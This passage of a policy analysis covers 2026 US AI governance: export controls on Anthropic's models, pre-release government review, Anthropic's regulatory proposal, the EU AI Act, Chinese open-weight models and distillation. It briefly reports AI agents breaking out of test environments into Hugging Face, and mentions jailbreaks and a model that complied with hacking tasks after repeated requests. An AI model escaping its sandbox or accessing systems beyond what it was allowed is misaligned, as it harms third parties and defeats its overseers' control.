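A model's answers are the easier case. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that what a model writes is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as conduct would be worse because the government could then decide what models are allowed to say. Speech can still be unlawful if it is fraudulent or part of a crime. But the June order stopped Fable 5 from discussing contract law or poetry with anyone, as well as exploits, and a court that accepted Barthold's view would ask why the government needed such a broad restriction.

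In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. United States* that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The next year another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech. The analogy to model weights is imperfect, because both cases involved code that programmers write and read to exchange ideas. Weights look less like speech, since they are billions of numbers that a training run produces automatically and nobody reads.

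*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, if only because a court might strike down a system without them. The protections would also benefit developers of open-weight models, who have the strongest claim to be publishing something.

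The best-known protections of this kind come from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. A censor could hold a film back only for a short, fixed period before going to court, had to prove to the court that the film was unprotected, and had to allow a prompt decision by a judge. Courts require less protection when a licensing scheme does not depend on the content of speech, and Commerce would argue that it was controlling Fable 5's capabilities rather than the views expressed in its output.

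Lutnick's letter had none of these protections. It applied "until further notice", gave Anthropic no evidence about the jailbreak, and left a customer to bring the matter before a judge. Under rules like those in *Freedman*, Commerce would have had to take its evidence to court within days of the shutdown.

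## Government review before release: the June 2026 executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order offering developers a voluntary review of their most capable models before release. Officials were still designing that review in late June when they asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed and limited the model to a small group of customers for 13 days.

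### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about cybersecurity and does not use the terms "dual-use" or "weapon". It creates a category, "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities reach a certain threshold.

Trump left his officials to set the threshold. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do. The NSA director consults other officials, then decides whether a model meets the threshold. Those officials may share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

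President Biden's 2023 order used a public compute threshold, so developers could determine themselves whether they had to report. Trump's order uses capability instead, which is a more direct measure of the danger, but a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered. The new category also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which Biden's order listed first.

Participating developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they choose with officials. The order sets no limit on how long the public waits after that. News reports, including Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, often describe the period instead as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft of the order asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

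The order also directed the Treasury to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse would coordinate who scans which software, verify reported flaws, and prioritize patches. Project Glasswing had shown the need for this, since it reported flaws much faster than they were patched. Anthropic promised to join the clearinghouse as part of its 30 June commitments.

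According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The final order rules out using its section on frontier models to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the order "expressly forbids" such a requirement, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

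The clause stops agencies from citing this section of the order as authority for a licence, but a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore still require an export licence, as it did ten days later. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. According to The Information, Altman told staff the same day that the government had asked for a staggered release.

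The request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 came from the White House, where the national cyber director's staff and the science and technology policy office both made it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios's source said officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

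OpenAI's tests support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found flaws in the Firefox browser and in Chromium, the software behind Chrome, but OpenAI rated it below Critical because it did not build a complete working attack on its own.

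The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI gave access to a small group of partners, 20 according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026), and told the government who they were. On the same day, Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, so for a short time customers could get the newest models from both companies only if officials had seen their names.

It is unclear how much say officials had over the list. OpenAI said that it shared names and the government gave feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). But Altman wrote in his memo to staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Both descriptions could refer to the same procedure, but approval implies that officials could reject a customer.

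OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest route to a wider release, but said it should not become the "long-term default". It argued that such a process keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, network defenders and foreign partners.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that all three models would go on general sale on 9 July.

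### How voluntary the review was

News reports described the July launch as a "green light" from the government. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official cited the June executive order and said that meetings and tests were voluntary and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies".

This is probably legally correct, since no public record shows a licence requirement for GPT-5.6. But it leaves out the export power that Commerce had just used against Anthropic. When Lutnick asked whether everyone in government had approved GPT-5.6, his controls on Fable 5 were still in force. If OpenAI had refused, it might have faced no consequences, or it might have been unable to offer its new product worldwide, and Altman had no published rule for judging the risk. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's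 ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

There is also evidence that OpenAI had motives besides fear. It had begun working with officials before the Anthropic order, and it had its own interest in avoiding a dangerous launch. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that companies need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". The pressure also varied. In September OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical and released it broadly without mentioning any official request to hold it back. OpenAI probably had a real choice in June, but it had to decide without knowing what would happen if it refused.

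The finished review framework did little to clarify this. Officials showed a draft to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules", and on 9 September a coalition letter (ARI, 2026) urged Trump to release the framework. According to Semafor, people in the industry also worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew little about.

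There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, because developers could train their models to pass known tests and foreign governments could learn what worries the NSA. But these reasons do not justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review lasts and what happens when a company disagrees with the result.

### Amodei's proposal

On 10 June, two days before the Commerce order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his plan for government control of frontier models. He welcomed Trump's executive order as a step towards a larger government role and asked for binding rules. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if designers or operators make mistakes. He wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse a release.

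The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, gives the details. It would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic accepted that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggested that a capability threshold might eventually make sense.

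These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the first three worse. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, give it access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and let it publish its criticisms. A government agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models, or limits on a model already in use.

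Amodei insisted on protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's framework offers several such safeguards, which lawmakers could combine as they liked. The table compares them with what Commerce did to Anthropic two days later.

| | Anthropic's proposal with these safeguards | The order of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the danger | The developer, and an evaluator with no financial interest in it | Commerce, after a report from Amazon and government tests that remain unpublished |
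| Risks that count | The four listed risks | Use by foreign military intelligence; the spread of an emerging technology |
| Grounds for acting | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | The department's own judgement of the risk |
| How the government acts | A lawsuit, with temporary measures in an emergency that lapse unless a court upholds them | A confidential letter, effective at once and "until further notice" |
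| Equal treatment | The same standards for all covered models of equal capability | Two models from one company |
| Appeal | Fast review by a court | No challenge under the usual statute on federal agencies |
| Effect on a model already on sale | Limits on use and access as needed to reduce the risk | A licence requirement for every foreign national, which led Anthropic to shut out everyone |

Anthropic and the Commerce Department agreed that the government should be able to take a dangerous model off the market, but differed on the evidence and procedure required. Under Anthropic's proposal, Amazon's report could not have justified a shutdown, because Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and would not count as independent. An evaluator, or Anthropic itself, would have had to find a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor,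 so the government would probably have had no grounds to act unless an evaluator disagreed.

The limit on the agency's discretion is a weakness in the proposal, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of danger, even if NSA specialists had found something that the evaluator missed. Developers would also have a reason to play down risks, since reporting a significant risk would give the agency grounds to act, and the agency could not act on a risk that a developer had played down until an evaluator contradicted the developer. Anthropic proposes to address this by penalising false statements, protecting whistleblowers and letting evaluators publish their disagreements. These measures would help against lying, but less against a developer that avoids looking for evidence of risk.

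The proposal is also milder than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it carries passengers. Anthropic's framework suggests licences only for evaluators and has no equivalent certificate for models, so a developer could release a model before the agency had a chance to object.

### Objections to licensing and to review before release

Opponents of licensing said the events of June amounted to an informal version of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team was creating a "de facto licensing regime" that would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policies. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, saw a system without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Without published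 criteria or a right of appeal, officials could favour one company over another without outsiders knowing.

A law like the one Amodei proposed would answer much of this criticism, because it would have public criteria and judicial review. But lawmakers could still regulate the wrong things, a problem Amodei says Anthropic has had with its own safety policy. He writes that with a rigid list, requirements that matter little can easily take up 95 per cent of compliance work while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list.

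This was why Anthropic had previously supported laws that required only disclosure. Amodei changed his mind because he thought Mythos Preview had made the danger concrete. His argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where there is now a good deal of evidence. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come after those, so the case for detailed rules is less settled for both.

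People who want limits on development itself make the opposite complaint, that review before release comes too late. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it.

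This side gained new evidence in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from the company's test environments, so the harm did not depend on a public release. Forlini reports that Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. Trump's executive order covers access before release and does not limit training. Anthropic's framework would require developers to assess the risks of models they use internally, but its remedies also concern deployment.

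These break-ins are strong evidence that officials should examine models earlier, but weaker evidence for a ban on development, because better isolation of the test environments might have prevented them. Amodei replies that lawmakers should start with the dangers now emerging, though he allows that later models may need rules closer to those for nuclear materials.

### The September accord and its deadlines

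The administration chose company pledges over a new law. On 29 September, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his administration's new official name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, though the White House lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

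The accord is one page long. It asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluation and independent board-level oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Its text mentions possible future laws or regulations.

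The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum on Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls.
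- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are partly a response to the summer's break-ins. The White House wants them to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls could therefore catch problems during development that a pre-release review would miss.

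The pledges remain voluntary. A company can meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor, which risks what Anthropic's framework calls "evaluator shopping", where companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Anthropic had suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

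### The European Union's approach

The European Union regulates the same models as products. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic chose the same threshold for its framework, and the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule is ten times as high.

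A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need the Commission's approval before selling the model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, then ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

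A developer in Europe therefore knows which law applies and can read its duties in advance, which OpenAI could not do in June. The Act gives officials room for judgement too, since "systemic risk" is a broad term, but they must use it under published rules.

The Commission's powers cover the European market, and the Act excludes AI systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it could not settle a dispute like the Pentagon's over Claude. The Act also offers no protection from American export law, and European customers could not have used it to regain access to Fable 5 when the model became unavailable in June.

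## Open-weight models, distillation and China

The Commerce Department could shut down Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, but it cannot shut down a model whose weights are already on other people's computers. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. In November 2026, one of these companies, Moonshot AI, posted the weights of a model that matched Mythos 5 in British tests of hacking ability.

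### Why a published model escapes control

A developer can monitor, restrict or withdraw a model it hosts, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training. AISI's testers did not need to do this when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, because it complied after they repeated the request a few times.

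Export law stops applying at about the moment a model's weights are published, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exempt published technology. The 2025 control on model weights had the same exemption. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that it is contradictory for the United States to build elaborate controls to slow China's AI development and then leave out most open-source work. The exemption has a practical justification, though, because a licence requirement for a file that anyone can download would mostly burden people who obey the law.

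Any BIS control therefore has to apply before publication. BIS could require an American developer to get a licence before sending unpublished weights abroad. Forbidding the developer to publish them would be a bigger step and might violate the First Amendment. Just Security argues that licensing open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access without preventing misuse inside the United States. A rule for American developers also would not cover the weights that Chinese companies publish.

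### Whether export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that developers or users have to pass through and that a government can reach. Judged by that test, a few stages in the life of a model look more promising than the published file:

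- **Weights before publication.** They are still subject to the EAR, and the developer can still protect them from theft. This helps only with American models.
- **Chips.** Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and BIS already controls these. Running a finished model is much cheaper. By AISI's estimate, a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 in model usage, so a chip shortage would hardly stop a single attacker.
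- **Hosted American models.** If Chinese developers improve their models by training them on American models' answers, cutting off their access might slow them down.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) are more pessimistic in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. They concede that a model as good at hacking as Mythos could give an attacker real advantages if its safeguards failed, but argue that the United States cannot stop such abilities from spreading by denying access. Their first evidence is that after three years of tightening American controls on chips, the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed, perhaps because the controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

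They also argue that when the US government shows it can remove a service overnight, foreign customers lose trust in US services and look for one it cannot remove. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised its "borderless" access. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted a model as free from the risk of export controls. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models made up under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

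Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Z.ai must have started building GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order only gave the company a selling point for it. OpenRouter's figures exclude direct use of Claude and ChatGPT. Nobody knows how fast the gap would have closed if Chinese companies could have bought any chips they wanted.

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, sees the end of the June order as a sign that a control is hard to sustain while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That availability may have influenced officials, but they lifted the order only after Anthropic had added a safeguard and made several promises. In August, Just Security published a more moderate version of the argument, that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. If the aim is to gain time, the value of a control depends on how far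 behind the open-weight models are.

### How far open-weight models trail

The best measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking come from AISI. It finds an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counts the months between their releases. In July 2026 it estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

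AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography at levels from technically minded beginner to specialist with over ten years' experience. It also tested the models on its cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had completed in April. AISI ran each model on that range ten times and compared the average number of steps completed.

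In December AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports tests of Moonshot's newest model on three new ranges with stronger defences. AISI concluded that the lag had "broadly held".

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
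| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None named; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Three new ranges | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months to release, 5 to the weights |

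AISI gives the short tasks more weight than The Last Ones because it has many more of them. A model can also stall on a range because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the skill for the next step. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models in July, so it probably underestimated them slightly. In the December tests, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed the hardest range.

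Another result from July comes from a joint test of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading US models averaged 76.2 per cent. This result is compatible with a lag of a few months, although it seems to suggest a much larger gap. The joint test compared Kimi K3 with the best models of the day, whereas a lag in months compares a new open-weight model with older models from the leading companies. When closed models improve quickly, a few months' delay can mean a large difference in scores.

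The lag in hacking is similar to the lag in general ability, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) put at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

### What the lag buys defenders

A restriction on a model helps defenders only while the restriction lasts and attackers cannot get a comparable unrestricted model elsewhere.

The June order lasted 18 days, so it could have given defenders at most that much extra time. It gave them none for the flaws in Amazon's report, because a Chinese open-weight model could already reproduce the results.

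Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview did more to delay attackers. If Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are about equally good at hacking, attackers had to wait about seven months, from April until November, for open weights of that quality. This falls within the six to 12 months that Anthropic had predicted for rival models. But by 2 November maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws reported to them, or about 12 per cent. Many of those reports were recent, and some serious flaws were presumably fixed first. Even so, seven months was too short for volunteers to fix most of the flaws the models had found.

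The lag can also be expressed as a difference in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an estimate from February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks longer than the best open-weight ones can by a factor of

2^(lag in months ÷ 4.7)

If open-weight models lag the best closed model by four months, defenders who have the closed model can expect it to manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as an attacker's open-weight model can. If the lag is seven months, the ratio is about 2.8. This advantage is useful but not overwhelming. It was probably larger in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the trend.

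Once an open-weight model is released, attackers can use it without safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers did not need to jailbreak it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

The seven-month estimate also does not apply to every attacker. In his June letter, Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the threat, and a Chinese intelligence service may be able to use a Chinese company's model before the public gets the weights. The relevant lag for such a user is between American companies' models and the best models inside Chinese laboratories, and outsiders cannot measure that lag.

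### Distillation and the September advisory

Restricting access to hosted models would gain more time if it slowed rival developers themselves. Whether it would depends on distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to imitate the rest. The developer never sees the teacher's weights. The resulting student is much cheaper to run and can learn selected skills this way, but not everything the teacher can do.

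Chinese researchers have described the practice openly. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to companies short of computing power because they pay for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

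On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of industrial-scale distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

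According to the advisory, the companies got around American developers' regional restrictions through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide who sent them. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of engineers. If a developer blocked one route, the companies' software switched automatically to another. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altering answers risks giving worse service to paying customers who are wrongly suspected.

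The agencies' allegations specify which American models each company used and often which skills it sought. They say MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. But for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the companies they discuss at greatest length, the agencies don't provide the account records or prompts that outsiders would need to check their conclusions.

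One of the lists also has inconsistent dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the stated period and months after DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3, but this is a careless error in a document meant to establish responsibility.

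The agencies say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The schedule would have been tight. Fable 5 was on sale from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai by 17 July, which left the company less than three weeks of access. The claim could still be true, because developers can add distilled data late in training.

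Other accusations came before the advisory. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people thought to be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. An April 2026 White House memo, quoted by the national security site Lawfare, described campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

China's embassy in Washington dismissed the April accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the embassy had also said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. When US Commerce Department officials raised the matter privately in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft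 of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitment, a US official told Reuters.

### How much of China's progress it explains

The same official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The advisory calls it the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, also called distillation part of the reason, according to Just Security.

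The size of the lag does not establish whether a developer is copying models or working independently. A developer that copies a model has to wait for it to appear, and an independent developer could also be a few months behind because it works more slowly. The best test would be to cut off distillation and see whether the lag grows, but nobody has managed to do that.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly on the hacking tests in July even though, if the agencies are right, it had learned from Fable 5. This may be because Fable 5's classifiers block most requests about hacking, and the skills the agencies accuse Moonshot of taking were mostly in software engineering, mathematics and training methods. About three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the model underlying Fable 5. Moonshot may have improved its models' hacking ability through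 its own work, or general coding skill taken from American models may have carried over to hacking. If general coding skill did carry over, a developer cannot keep a dangerous skill from spreading just by blocking dangerous answers.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's case also depends partly on how Chinese companies closed the gap. If they did it mainly through their own engineering, stricter access rules would achieve little. If they depend on answers from American models, the rules could matter, but American companies would have to enforce them much better than they have so far. Verifying customers more strictly would probably do more than an order barring all foreigners, since a transfer station can just as easily buy subscriptions in an American's name.

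### Does calling it theft change the law?

Distillation is not illegal, according to Reuters, although officials and commentators often call it theft. The three agencies themselves describe it as a "legitimate and useful technique" and accuse the Chinese companies mainly of breaking terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, so they may have a claim for breach of contract. This is hard to enforce against an anonymous account behind a proxy. Some of the methods, such as opening accounts under false identities, might break other laws.

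The advisory also creates no legal duties. Export controls don't easily cover distillation, because the developer of the student model receives the teacher model's answers, not its weights. Unless those answers contain controlled technical information, Commerce would have to rely on its disputed claim from June that using a hosted model is an export.

Congress would have to pass a law to change the legal position, or the government would have to use powers such as sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded to the wider campaign against Chinese models with a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Many of them have a commercial interest in avoiding such restrictions, most obviously Nvidia, because people who run open-weight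 models need chips.

### Chinese models inside American companies

Another concern in the American debate over Chinese models is that Americans will use them. Lawfare lists censorship and sensitive data flowing to Beijing among the risks that people raise. The models appeal to users because they are cheap and easy to adapt. For hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved reliably, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek.

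Export controls don't restrict Chinese models coming into the United States. The government could instead use its power as a customer, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Claude, to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work.

The risk depends on how a company uses the model. If it sends its data to a service in China, the Chinese provider can read that data. A company that downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers doesn't need to send anything back to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. AISI lists both points among the benefits of open weights. A downloaded model could still contain hidden flaws or political bias, which is a good reason to test it before using it in a power station, but a less convincing reason to worry about using it to help someone find a holiday flat.

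### China's own controls

China also reviews AI models before release, but mainly to control what its own public can use. Its review is compulsory, unlike the American review of GPT-5.6. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, every public-facing AI service must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist providers, who are responsible for what their models produce.

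These rules cover services offered to the public in China and are not an export control. In *AI's new gatekeepers*, Li (2026) wrote in July that governments, including those of China and the United States, increasingly want a say in when companies release frontier models and who may use them. If Beijing applied any such pressure, it did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro four months later. Foreigners could then download a Chinese model as capable at hacking as the one Washington had tried to keep from them in June.

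## The comparison with nuclear weapons

On 30 June 2026, the day the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, CIA director John Ratcliffe likened frontier models to nuclear weapons. Governments control nuclear technology through secrecy, licences, inspections and deterrence. Whether those methods would suit AI depends on how similar the two technologies are.

### What officials and executives have said

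According to Digital Journal's *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026), CIA Director Ratcliffe told an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington that, for frontier models, it was "not misplaced to refer to their capabilities as akin to digital nuclear weapons". In the prepared text, which the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026), he said he had discussed this with the president's national security and economic advisers. He named no model and gave no evidence.

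He also proposed no restrictions. Most of the speech was about getting new technology to CIA officers faster, and he said the agency would "take smart risks". He seems to have meant that the models give a country great power, and that the CIA therefore needs them.

Dario Amodei had made a more careful comparison on 10 June, in the essay where he proposed regulating AI somewhat like aviation. He wrote that the most powerful systems might, perhaps "relatively soon", look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and would then threaten humanity as well as public safety. He said governments might then need stricter measures, but did not specify them. His example was severe biological risk, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and a catastrophe could be much worse than a cyberattack.

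Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei wrote that AI would reshape geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so". He wanted democracies to share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, he had compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He still prefers the aircraft comparison for the release of a model.

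In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that superintelligence might need an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The Biden administration was more inclined to stress the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), the national security adviser said AI differed from earlier technologies, including nuclear weapons, in several ways, the first being the speed of its development.

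### Superintelligence Strategy

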